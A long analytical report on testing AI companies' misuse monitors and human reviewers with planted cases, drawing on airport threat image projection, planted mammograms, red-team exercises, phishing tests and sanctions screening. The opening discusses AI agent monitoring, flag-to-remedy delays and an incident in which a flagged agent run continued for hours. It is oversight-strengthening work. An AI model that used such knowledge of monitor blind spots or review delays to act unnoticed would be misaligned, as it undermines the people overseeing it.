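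Anthropic's reviewers read so few transcripts that it would be difficult to keep them from suspecting tests. If five of the 50 transcripts they read each week were planted, the company would need 20 weeks to collect 100 decisions on planted transcripts, and reviewers would spend a tenth of their effort on tests. Those five might also be the only serious cases in the queue, so reviewers could come to assume that anything alarming was a test. The automated stages are much easier to measure. A few hundred planted transcripts would be hard to notice among 100,000 flags, as long as someone removed most of those that passed the automated stages before they reached the reviewers.

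Planted cases can also measure delay, which is GovAI's fourth recommendation and another of Apollo's proposed measures. Pistillo and colleagues divide delay into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A test that ended when the reviewer opened the case would have recorded a delay of only 18 minutes and left out the time the run continued after that.

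A surge of flags would lengthen the delay. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags for human review. Clearing them at 50 a week would take almost two years, although a company would presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency.

### Audit rules and control standards

None of the published audit rules or commitments covered here specifically requires planted tests, for customers or for agents. Charnock and colleagues describe the main provisions on outside scrutiny. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations. Those evaluations test the model, while a planted case tests the system and people around the model.

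Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess whether their safeguards against catastrophic risks are effective. They must also hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with that part of the law. The provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote don't require planted tests, but a developer could include them in its framework, which would give the auditor something specific to check. In California, developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. These summaries could include a miss rate on seeded flaws.

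The federal commitments are voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the September 2026 agreement between the White House and six companies as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

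These commitments do not include planted tests. The January standards could still include them, since the commitments leave the content of the standards open. The commitments also set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, which might contain more about testing, but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

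Outside evaluators working inside AI companies may introduce tests with planted misuse cases sooner than the rules do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring in March 2026, which Charnock and colleagues call the first assessment of this kind. METR found gaps in coverage but did not report testing what happened to flags after they were raised. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such assessments run continuously, with public reports at least every quarter, and that evaluators check whether flags reach suitable reviewers in time. Such an evaluator could also choose the planted cases and keep the register of them, so that the company would not control the test of its own system.

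## Inserted targets in airport and breast-cancer screening

Airports have run standing programmes of planted cases since at least the early 2000s, and one hospital has inserted known cancers into its routine breast screening. Baggage screeners and radiologists, much like a company's misuse reviewers, look through many harmless cases for a few harmful ones. People doing this work miss a larger share of harmful cases when those cases are rarer. Planting makes them more common, so it can improve the performance it measures.

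### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated X-ray images of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and training doesn't remove it. Later studies, including one that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2013, also found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

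The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a reviewer who confirms fraud every day could overlook a kind of misuse that turns up twice a year.

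Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such errors, separates two causes. A person with poor sensitivity can't tell targets from harmless objects. A person with a high threshold may tell them apart fairly well, but wants strong evidence before reporting anything. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A screener who catches 84% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless bags has a d′ of 2. Suppose targets become rare and the screener's threshold rises by half a standard deviation. The detection rate falls to 69% and the false alarm rate to 7%. d′ is still 2, but the miss rate has nearly doubled.

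Laboratory results mostly fit this pattern. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rarer, people's thresholds for reporting them rose, with an average effect of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change consistently. The true average may be smaller, because the smallest studies had the largest shifts, which can happen when weaker results go unpublished.

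The shift was also larger when people were told after every image whether they had answered correctly. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Misuse reviewers probably get much less feedback, so the effect on them may be smaller than in laboratory studies.

### Cancers planted in a working clinic

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists during their ordinary work. They chose 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, and gave them fictitious names, birth dates and record numbers. Over nine months they added these to the routine screening of a large hospital, where each case went to one of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising a planted case. They learned a case was planted only if they tried to file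 an abnormal report on it.

Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. This time they knew they were in a study, and half the cases had cancer.

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. In the laboratory, they missed 12% of the same cancers on average. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

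Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, because the two settings also differed in other ways. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is plausible, but people may also take more care when they know someone is scoring them. A cleaner experiment would be very hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their routine cases had cancer, and matching the clinic's prevalence in a laboratory would mean reading thousands of normal mammograms.

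The formula above gives a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may have become less sensitive as well as more cautious. Chen and Howe interpret the data the same way. The estimate is rough, though, because there were only 50 cancers.

For a company that wants to test its reviewers, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. The measured detection rate was 88% in the laboratory session, which was an open test, and 70% in the blind test. A company that gives its reviewers a labelled exercise in which half the conversations are misuse could overestimate their everyday performance by a similar amount.

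The 30% figure is not the hospital's miss rate on real patients either. Some of the 50 cancers came from mammograms that a radiologist had read as normal a year or two before screening found the disease. Including them probably made the set harder than a typical set of cancers. The estimate is also imprecise, since 15 misses in 50 give a 95% interval of about 19% to 44%.

The planted cases raised the prevalence of cancer in the clinic from about 0.3% to about 1%. Evans and colleagues thought this change was too small to affect the radiologists, and they may be right, since cancer was still rare. But these rounded figures imply that the clinic screened about 7,000 real mammograms over the period, of which about 21 showed cancer. The 50 planted cancers would then have outnumbered the real ones by more than two to one, even though only one or two appeared each week.

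### How planting changes the reviewers' work

At an AI company, planted cases raise prevalence most among the alerts that remain after the monitor has filtered the traffic. Suppose a monitor produces 1,090 alerts in a week, of which 90 are real misuse and 1,000 are false alarms. If the company plants 100 cases and the monitor flags 90 of them, reviewers will have 180 true alerts among 1,180, counting the planted ones. The share of true alerts rises from about 8% to about 15%.

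The planting doesn't affect a classifier with a fixed threshold, which flags any conversation that scores above, say, 0.8. The score depends on the conversation itself, so it is the same whether the company plants ten other cases that week or 10,000. (The planting would affect which conversations are flagged if the company adjusted the threshold to keep the number of alerts constant.) Reviewers have no fixed threshold, so they may become readier to uphold an alert if true cases become more common. Their detection rate would then rise for both planted and real cases.

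Experiments confirm that planting can have this effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a T or an O among similar shapes. In one experiment, the researchers planted extra targets, which raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%. Four in five of the planted targets were one letter and the rest were the other. The detection rate on the real trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter planted more often. For the other letter it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. The gain for the more common letter appeared even among students who never learned which displays were planted.

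When all the planted targets were one letter, people did not get better at detecting the other. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain the result.

A company that plants only fraud may therefore make its reviewers better at finding fraud without helping them find anything else. Its detection rate for planted fraud would be a poor guide to how well they detect other misuse, even kinds that were once just as easy to detect. The benefit may extend to other targets in the same broad category. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which frequently planting one tool helped people find another, rarer tool. But putting a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1% of them.

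A higher detection rate can come with more false alarms. Chen and Howe had students screen artificial images to test a method in which planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They compared it with the Australian practice of having two people read every mammogram. In the more realistic of their two experiments, planting increased both detections and false alarms, while sensitivity, the ability to tell images with targets from those without, stayed about the same. In the other experiment, participants took an average of 22.8 seconds to dismiss an image when targets were planted, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial.

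A company benefits when planted cases improve detection of real misuse, but this effect makes a single test misleading. Reviewers who catch 85% of cases during a month of heavy planting may catch a smaller share once the planting stops. This is less of a problem for a standing programme, because it measures reviewers under their normal working conditions. The company still has to keep the planting rate steady, or the detection rate might rise and fall with the number of planted cases.

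It can also plant fewer alerts. If ten planted alerts reach the reviewers each week instead of 90, the share of true alerts rises only from 8% to 9%. Another option is to plant harmless alerts alongside the harmful ones, as Evans and colleagues did. Keeping the share at 8% with 90 planted cases would take 1,000 planted false alarms, which would double the reviewers' workload. Fewer harmless cases would still help check whether reviewers have simply started to uphold more alerts.

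It is uncertain how much a rise from 8% to 15% would change reviewers' decisions, because most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled compared image sets with targets in 2% to 5% of images to sets with targets in about half.

### How threat image projection works

Airports plant targets partly because of the prevalence effect. Buser (2023) explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that passengers rarely carry bombs or guns, so screeners would almost never see one without planted targets. Threat image projection, which inserts these targets, makes threats appear more often, keeps screeners motivated and records how many they catch.

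The software has a library of X-ray images of weapons and bombs. While a passenger's bag goes through the machine, the software may insert one of these images at a random position in the X-ray image of the bag. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. The screener sees the combined image and has to decide whether it contains anything prohibited.

A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had projected one. If so, the projected threat disappears and the screener inspects the same bag again. Otherwise, colleagues search the bag or test it for explosives. The system records a hit when the screener catches a projected threat and a miss when the screener lets it pass. An airport can then calculate each screener's detection rate over, for example, six months. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who fall below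 a set level, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the results.

The immediate feedback keeps staff from searching a passenger's bag for a bomb that exists only on the screen. It also ends the test at the first stage, so threat image projection can show whether a screener pressed the button but not whether a colleague would have found the weapon in the bag. Likewise, a company that revealed its planted cases as soon as a reviewer upheld them couldn't use them to measure its end-to-end detection rate.

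This form of projection does not measure false alarms well either. The systems count the bags that screeners reject, but many of those contain forbidden liquids or laptops that passengers should have taken out. A screener can therefore get a better score by pressing the button more often, without getting better at recognising weapons. Some airports instead show screeners complete prerecorded images of bags, with and without threats, mainly for checked luggage. Staff can remove poor images beforehand and use the harmless bags to measure the false alarm rate.

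### How many projected threats it takes to judge a screener

The most thorough public study of these scores is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 screeners at the cabin-baggage checkpoints of one European airport from July 2015 to June 2019. The software projected a threat into 2.9% of bags. The screeners knew that the airport was monitoring them with projected threats.

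The team first asked how reliable the scores were. In this setting, reliability is the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in their detection rates:

reliability = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance due to chance)

A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores rank the screeners perfectly, and 0 that the ranking is pure luck. Researchers generally want at least 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person.

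Nobody knows the screeners' true rates, so the team estimated reliability by splitting each screener's results into two random halves. If the scores are reliable, screeners who do well on one half should also do well on the other. The team calculated the correlation between the halves for 10,000 random splits and averaged the correlations.

Reliability rises with the number of projected threats, following a standard formula. If r is the reliability of a test, a test k times as long has a reliability of

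kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For example, doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 1.4 / 1.7, or 0.82. The formula was derived for tests in which everyone answers similar questions. Projected threats vary widely in difficulty, but the formula still matched the airport's data well.

About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average detection rate stayed below 90%, which it did for the first five half-years. The number needed then rose:

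| Period | Threats for 0.7 | Threats for 0.8 | Threats for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Eighth half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

Screeners saw an average of 345 projected threats per half-year. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw fewer than the 324 needed for a reliability of 0.8, and none saw as many as 728. Most screeners' scores from that half-year were therefore too unreliable to justify penalties or compulsory training on their own.

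The likely cause is a ceiling effect. As more screeners approach a perfect score, their scores bunch together and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences. Suppose the average detection rate is 80% and screeners' true rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. With 100 projected threats each, chance adds an error of about 4 points, so reliability is 36 / (36 + 16), or about 0.7. If the average rises to 92% and the standard deviation of the true rates shrinks to 3 points, the chance error also falls, to 2.7 points, but reliability is only 9 / (9 + 7.4), or 0.55. Getting back to 0.7 would take about 190 projected threats per screener, close to the number the team found for the last half-year.

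It is less clear why the average rose. Screeners may have improved through experience and training, or the airport may have selected better ones. Screeners may also have learned the images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of every item, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. A screener who saw 345 projected threats in each of the eight half-years would have seen 2,760, so some repetition was inevitable. Without false alarm data, the team also can't rule out that screeners pressed the button more readily.

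Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. This makes it easier to tell good screeners from poor ones, but the new average cannot be compared with the old one.

Few AI companies could give each reviewer 100 planted cases. Giving four reviewers 100 each would take 80 weeks at Anthropic's rate of about 50 reviewed transcripts a week, with five planted. A company with such a small queue should probably report one rate for the whole team, as Evans and colleagues did when they treated the 14 radiologists as a single reader.

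Planted cases can also help test how working conditions affect detection. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time. Buser's thesis describes a four-month field study in which screeners worked for up to an hour in a separate room. Their detection rate fell over the session only when they had to inspect many images per minute. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. An AI company could check whether its reviewers miss more planted cases late in a shift or when the queue is long.

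### Projected threats compared with real items

A screener's score on projected threats may be reliable without showing how well the screener catches real ones. Buser and colleagues investigated this using the airport's covert tests. In each test, an undercover tester recruited by the airport made one attempt to carry a real or imitation weapon or another prohibited item through security. They analyzed 1,184 tests of about 470 screeners, all with items hidden in cabin bags.

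For each covert test, the team calculated how often the screener caught projected threats in the six months before and after it. They adjusted for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test. Screeners whose scores on projected threats were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the item in a covert test. For a screener who would otherwise catch 79% of the items, the average in the covert tests, that means catching about 85%.

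This is good evidence that the scores reflect a real skill, although "predict" is slightly too strong a word, since some of the projected threats came after the covert test. The study also covers only one airport. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues (2017), as Buser and colleagues describe it, had mixed results. In one analysis, the correlation between projected-threat scores and covert-test results was 0.31, so one accounted for about 10% of the variation in the other. A second data set showed no correlation, and Mitroff and colleagues concluded that the value of the scores remained unclear.

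Chance could explain some of the disagreement. The screeners in the newer study averaged only 2.5 covert tests each. With so few tests, one person's success rate has a standard error of about 26 percentage points, far more than the likely difference between a good screener and an average one. If the people in the earlier study also had only a few covert tests each, their results would have correlated weakly with any measure of skill, however good.

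The screeners caught projected threats more often than they caught real items. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a screener who catches 90% of projected threats would catch 90% of actual ones. They suggest the difference may arise partly because projected images can look unrealistic, with visual flaws that give them away.

The 79% detection rate in the covert tests depends on how hard the airport made them, so it isn't the true detection rate either. The odds of catching the most complex tests were about an eighth of the odds for the simplest. If screeners caught 90% of the simplest, for instance, they would catch about 52% of the most complex. A different mix of tests could therefore have produced a much higher or lower average, and the airport's mix may not match the methods real smugglers choose.

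Covert tests are useful mainly because they can cover more of the checkpoint, including searches of bags and passengers, which threat image projection leaves out. They also remind screeners that a threat may be real. A screener who sees only projected threats might assume that a suspicious bag is safe once the system reports that it hasn't projected anything. But covert tests take a lot of staff time, and the airport had about 1,000 projected threats for every covert test in the analysis. It makes sense to use projected threats to follow changes from month to month, and covert tests to check whether managers are interpreting the scores correctly.

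Covert tests in the United States produced much worse results. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general sends undercover testers through airport checkpoints, and in a 2015 test the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. The European screeners missed 21%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the items, their difficulty and the parts of the checkpoint tested may all have differed. Covert tests can also overstate detection if someone warns the staff in advance.

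Researchers have offered different explanations for the American failures. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a 95% miss rate among baggage screeners as an example of how often people miss rare targets. Live Science reports another possible factor, that people often overlook a second item in an image after finding the first. Both may have contributed, but an overall failure rate can't show whether a screener missed the items on the X-ray image, a colleague missed them in a search, or a machine failed to detect them.

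Threat image projection could help separate these explanations. If screeners caught most projected threats while testers were getting most real items through, either the projected threats were too easy or the failures lay elsewhere in the checkpoint. But the US government restricts the release of the projection data, as Becker and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

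## Penetration tests and simulated attacks on live networks

Organisations attack their own computer networks to test the defences. In a penetration test, skilled testers look for ways into a system and report the weaknesses they find. In a red-team exercise, they also pursue a goal, such as reaching the payment system, and try to avoid being noticed, so the exercise also tests the people defending the network. Two cheaper methods can be run much more often. Automated attack simulation replays scripted attacks on the network, and engineers can also write fake records of an attack straight into the logs.

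A red team changes its plan when something fails, so an exercise shows whether a determined intruder could reach the goal before anyone stopped them. A scripted attack is the same every time, so it can show whether a system that once caught it still does. A fake record placed in the logs tests only the software that reads them and the people who respond to its alerts. It can't reveal a broken sensor (the software that watches a machine or network and writes the logs), because the record is in the log whether or not the sensor works.

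### From fake records to red teams

Microsoft used all of these methods on its Azure cloud service, as Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann explain in *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (2017). They doubted that a public benchmark for cloud attacks would ever exist, partly because a real attack could leave as few as two entries in the relevant logs. Microsoft's engineers therefore had to make their own test data, and they used more demanding tests as a detection system matured.

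The Office 365 security team first tested its model for detecting unusual activity with fake records, because it had no attacks to try it on. The team created an account called "eviluser", gave it arbitrary activity and checked that it came top of the list of alerts. This was a liveness check, and Siva Kumar and colleagues warn that such data may look nothing like a real attacker's.

The next step was to run common attack tools in the environment and look for their traces in the logs. This also tests the sensors. But if engineers then adjust the model to catch those traces, it may detect the tool and miss other attacks.

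Siva Kumar and colleagues got their best data from red teams, whose exercises came closest to real attacks. But red teams are expensive and typically ran an exercise only once every four months, while analysts were building new detections all the time. If each exercise counted as one case, collecting the 85 cases needed to notice a fall in detection from 90% to 80% would take 28 years. Scoring was also slow, because a tester's notes might record only that they ran a certain tool at a certain time, and analysts then had to find the matching log entries. A register of planted cases avoids most of that work.

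### Attack logs written by AI

In May 2026 Microsoft described using AI models to write fake log entries. The model receives a description of an attack technique and of what the attacker did, and produces entries with details such as which program ran, which program started it and the command used. Microsoft first tried a series of prompts, then three AI agents, one to write the entries, one to criticise them and one to suggest improvements.

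Microsoft compared the results with logs from simulated attacks and calculated recall, the share of the expected entries that the model produced. The agents did much better than the prompts alone. But extra entries don't lower recall. If a model writes 50 entries and 10 of them match the 10 in the original log, its recall is 100%, even though the other 40 match nothing.

The matching was also lenient. Another AI model judged whether two entries meant the same thing, and a program's name alone could match an entry that gave its full location. Microsoft found that the agents' logs still differed noticeably from real ones in file locations, commands and service names, which limits their use for testing how well detection works. It has tried training a model to reproduce real logs more exactly, but this would need far more labelled data. For now, Microsoft presents synthetic logs as a supplement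 to attacks staged in a lab, useful mainly for designing detection rules and testing them early on.

An AI company faces a similar trade-off when it plants test conversations. Pasting an AI-written fraud conversation into the stored transcripts is quicker than sending it from a test account, but it does not test the stages before storage.

### SAIBERSOC

In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) describe a tool for planting attacks in the traffic of a security operations centre, the team that watches a network and investigates alerts. They took the idea from LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory whose staff also have to know whether their detectors work without knowing how many real events there are to detect.

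The tool starts from a library of recorded network traffic, each recording covering one phase of an attack, such as scanning for targets or breaking in. It joins recordings in a realistic order to form a complete attack and changes the network addresses to match the organisation being tested. Because the tool assigns the attacker and victim machines, it also produces the answer key. It then feeds the attack to the sensors, either mixed into live traffic or in a separate copy of the system that replays old traffic.

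The sensors raise alerts as they would for a real attack. Analysts don't know the type of attack, its timing or its targets, and they investigate and write reports as usual. The tool then compares the details in their reports with the answer key. The score therefore covers the whole path from sensor to report, and nobody has to judge each case by hand.

To test whether the method could detect a small change in a security operations centre, the team recruited 124 master's students, who worked in 63 groups, nearly all pairs. The students used the real monitoring system of a university department, cut off from the live network and fed with recorded traffic. About half the groups had the default set of 19,731 detection rules. The others had the same set without 2,753 rules about things like chat software, which the university didn't consider a security problem. Neither planted attack triggered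 any of the removed rules, so all the groups received the same alerts about the attacks, but those with the smaller rule set had fewer irrelevant alerts to read.

After half an hour of introduction and practice, the groups had 50 minutes to look for attacks and could then report up to five incidents. One planted attack raised many high-priority alerts and the other raised exactly one. A group got credit for finding an attack if it correctly named both the attacker's and the victim's addresses.

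| Result | Default rules (32 groups) | Fewer rules (31 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the attack with many alerts | 10 (31%) | 12 (39%) |
| Found the attack with one alert | 9 (28%) | 17 (55%) |
| Found both | 1 (3%) | 7 (23%) |
| Found neither | 14 (44%) | 9 (29%) |

Removing the irrelevant alerts roughly doubled the share of groups that found the attack that had a single alert. (Rosso and colleagues say these groups were three times more likely to find it, but that figure is an odds ratio.) The difference for the other attack was small enough to be due to chance. An AI company could likewise use planted cases to check whether a new filter for false alarms helps its reviewers notice real misuse.

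The groups with fewer rules also filed slightly more reports about things other than the planted attacks, an average of 1.9 each compared with 1.7. This may be because they had more time or were more willing to report anything odd. The students had an incentive to over-report, since finding a planted attacker earned them half a bonus point in the exam and there was no penalty for wrong reports.

Rosso and colleagues considered the attack with one alert more advanced than the attack with many alerts, yet more groups found it (26, compared with 22). Of the groups that found it, 85% correctly identified how the attacker had got in, compared with 45% for the attack with many alerts. People who write planted cases may also misjudge which ones will be hard, so it is safer to measure their difficulty.

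The experiment shows that planted attacks can reveal a difference between two configurations. It doesn't show how often professional analysts miss attacks, because the students had little training and the experiment included only two attacks. The test was also only partly blind, because the students knew that the traffic contained at least one attack. That makes it more striking that over a third of the groups found neither.

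### What red teams find on live networks

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends red teams against the networks of public bodies and companies, usually at their request, and occasionally publishes the results. CISA (2023) describes a three-month exercise at a large infrastructure organisation. The team hid while it spread through the network in the first phase, and nobody noticed, so neither its presence nor its movements were detected before it began trying to get caught in the second phase.

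The team carried out 13 actions meant to provoke a response. For each, CISA described where the defenders should have detected it and what they should have done. The actions included sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, locking administrators out of their accounts and creating new administrator accounts. Ten of the 13 drew no reaction. In the other three cases, someone stopped the team's collection of account information and isolated the machine, antivirus software deleted a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack.

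Three of the 13 actions drew a reaction, a rate of 23% with a 95% interval of about 8% to 50%. The interval should probably be wider, because all 13 actions tested the same staff and tools. The reactions also differed in value. Deleting a famous malicious file shows little more than that the antivirus software was running, and the ransomware was discovered because employees reported it.

This organisation commissioned regular penetration tests and fixed what they found. CISA's team could find no easy way in through more than three million internet addresses and had to trick employees by email instead. The penetration tests had evidently helped to keep intruders out, but they had not led the organisation to fix its failure to notice an intruder already inside.

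In 2023 a CISA team attacked a large federal agency without notice and went undetected throughout the attack phase, which lasted about five months. After reaching its main goals, the team switched to a wider and often cruder range of methods to attract attention. A bug in the team's software once sent 8 gigabytes of traffic through the network in an afternoon, and the agency's tools didn't classify it as unusual.

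Another exercise shows how easily a tip-off can change the result. According to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the red team got in through a serious flaw in a public web server, then reported the flaw through official channels so that the organisation could fix it. The defenders detected much of the team's activity on their Linux machines only after this report. Over the next few weeks they cut off most of the team's access, then agreed to stand down so that the exercise could continue. Their response shows that they could hunt an intruder once they knew where to look, but it is weak evidence that they would have found one unprompted.

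CISA ran two exercises at the same time, with nearly identical methods, at a government organisation and a water utility. Starks reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (2026) that three employees at the utility clicked on a malicious link, and the defenders isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the government organisation, the red team broke into the security staff's email and watched alerts about its own activity arrive, but nobody responded to them.

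The government organisation's sensors had raised alerts, and the failure came afterwards. The software had rated the alerts low or medium, and staff were dealing with thousands of false alarms, some of them rated higher. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the organisation had several security operations centres whose staff didn't communicate and couldn't see one another's tools. A test that counted alerts would have recorded the attack as detected.

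After the utility stopped the first attack, its IT contacts gave the red team the access that a successful attack would have given it, so that CISA could test the later defences as well. The team got much further before the defenders caught it again, near the systems that control the physical plant. An AI company can do the same when its monitor catches or misses certain cases too reliably, by planting some of them directly in the reviewers' queue. It should report the reviewers' detection rate on those cases separately, since they bypassed the monitor.

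Quick detection did not protect everything. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the red team eventually gained full control of both networks and could access every employee's cloud email at the utility.

CISA's published exercises show that a well-run organisation can fail to notice an intruder for months. They can't provide an average detection rate, because most of the organisations volunteered and CISA publishes few of its results.

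### Europe's rules for banks

Some banks and other financial firms in the European Union must undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers study the firm's likely attackers and imitate them. The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which supplements the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

The tests have to be secret. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about them, and the project gets a codename that outsiders can't connect with the firm. The European Commission reasons that security staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result. Other employees may be told only if there is a strong reason, such as a defender having spotted the attack, and the authority's test managers agree.

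The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks, which makes the test harder to keep secret. The test is also riskier because the testers work on live systems that support critical functions and could crash them or lose data. The firm has to manage these risks throughout, and defenders who mistake the test for a real attack can add to them.

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. After the test, the testers and defenders replay the attack step by step. This is probably the best way for the defenders to learn from it, but they will then recognise the same attack in future. So in a standing programme, a company could hold these sessions only on cases it is about to retire.

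### Simulated phishing

Many organisations also test their staff with simulated phishing, harmless emails that imitate the ones criminals use to steal passwords or install malicious software. They record who clicks and who reports the message. These tests are cheap enough to run every month.

The click rate doesn't measure how often an organisation misses an attack, because one employee's report can be enough to alert the security team. The water utility in CISA's exercise did well even though three employees clicked. The share of staff who report a message may therefore matter more. If 100 employees receive a message and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. In practice, the chance is likely to be lower for a convincing message, because every employee is less likely to report it.

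Click rates also depend on how convincing the message is. In the exercise that CISA described in 2023, the red team sent tailored emails to seven people, built rapport with some of them and invited them to online meetings. Two of the seven ran the team's software. In the exercise with the flawed web server, one of 13 people did. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, and the messages also differed, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the second group was more careful.

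In a regular programme of phishing tests, a change in difficulty can hide a real improvement. Suppose 5% of staff click on a crude prize offer and 25% click on a convincing message about their holiday allowance. In January, 80% of the test emails are prize offers and the rest are about holidays, so the overall click rate is 9%. Training then cuts both rates by a fifth, to 4% and 20%. But by June the security team has made the tests harder, and 80% of the emails are about holidays. The overall rate is now about 17%. Managers would see the click rate nearly double, although staff had become better at resisting both kinds of message.

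The trend in click rates is meaningful only if the organisation keeps the mix of messages constant or reports the click rate for each message separately. It should also choose at random who gets which message. Otherwise, the convincing ones might go mostly to the finance department one month and to the engineers the next. When staff start to recognise an old message, the organisation can send it to a random half of them and its replacement to the other half. The difference between the two click rates then estimates how much of any later change is due to the new message.

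## Test transactions, secret shoppers and undercover customers

Banks and other financial firms have to check their customers and payments against government lists of people and companies under sanctions. Among UK firms that screened their customers, 95% had found no sanctioned client since 2022 and 98% had found no sanctioned payment, according to *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms. Either these firms have no dealings with sanctioned people or their systems are missing them, and they can't tell which from their own records. Regulators have therefore begun to test the systems with names they choose themselves.

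### Synthetic names in sanctions screening

In 2022 the FCA began using a tool, built in-house, that tests screening systems with synthetic data. Two KPMG consultants, writing for the trade body UK Finance, explain that each firm loads the data into its own system. Some of the names in the data match the official sanctions list exactly, and others differ slightly, for example in spelling. The test shows which names raise an alert.

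Any working system with an up-to-date list should catch an exact name, so testing with one shows little more than whether the system is running. But the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) reports that some systems could not raise an alert for certain names on the official list, and that some firms couldn't justify the omissions. In the 2026 report, the overall results were 90% for exact names and 75% for altered ones.

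The FCA describes those figures as the share of alerts that identified the right party, which isn't the same as the share of planted names that raised an alert. If a bank loads 1,000 sanctioned names and its system raises 800 alerts, of which 720 point to the right person, 90% of the alerts are correct but the detection rate is 72%. The FCA may have meant the detection rate, because it presents the figures as evidence of how well firms identify sanctioned people. It doesn't give the number of names behind the figures, so nobody else can check which rate they measure.

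The reasons for the misses are more useful than the percentages, because a firm can fix the underlying faults without knowing its overall detection rate. Some systems excluded one-word names and names containing digits by default. Others scored how closely two names matched, and a title or honorific could pull the score below the alert threshold. Some long names exceeded the system's character limit and failed without raising an alert. Several firms had to ask their software vendor for an explanation.

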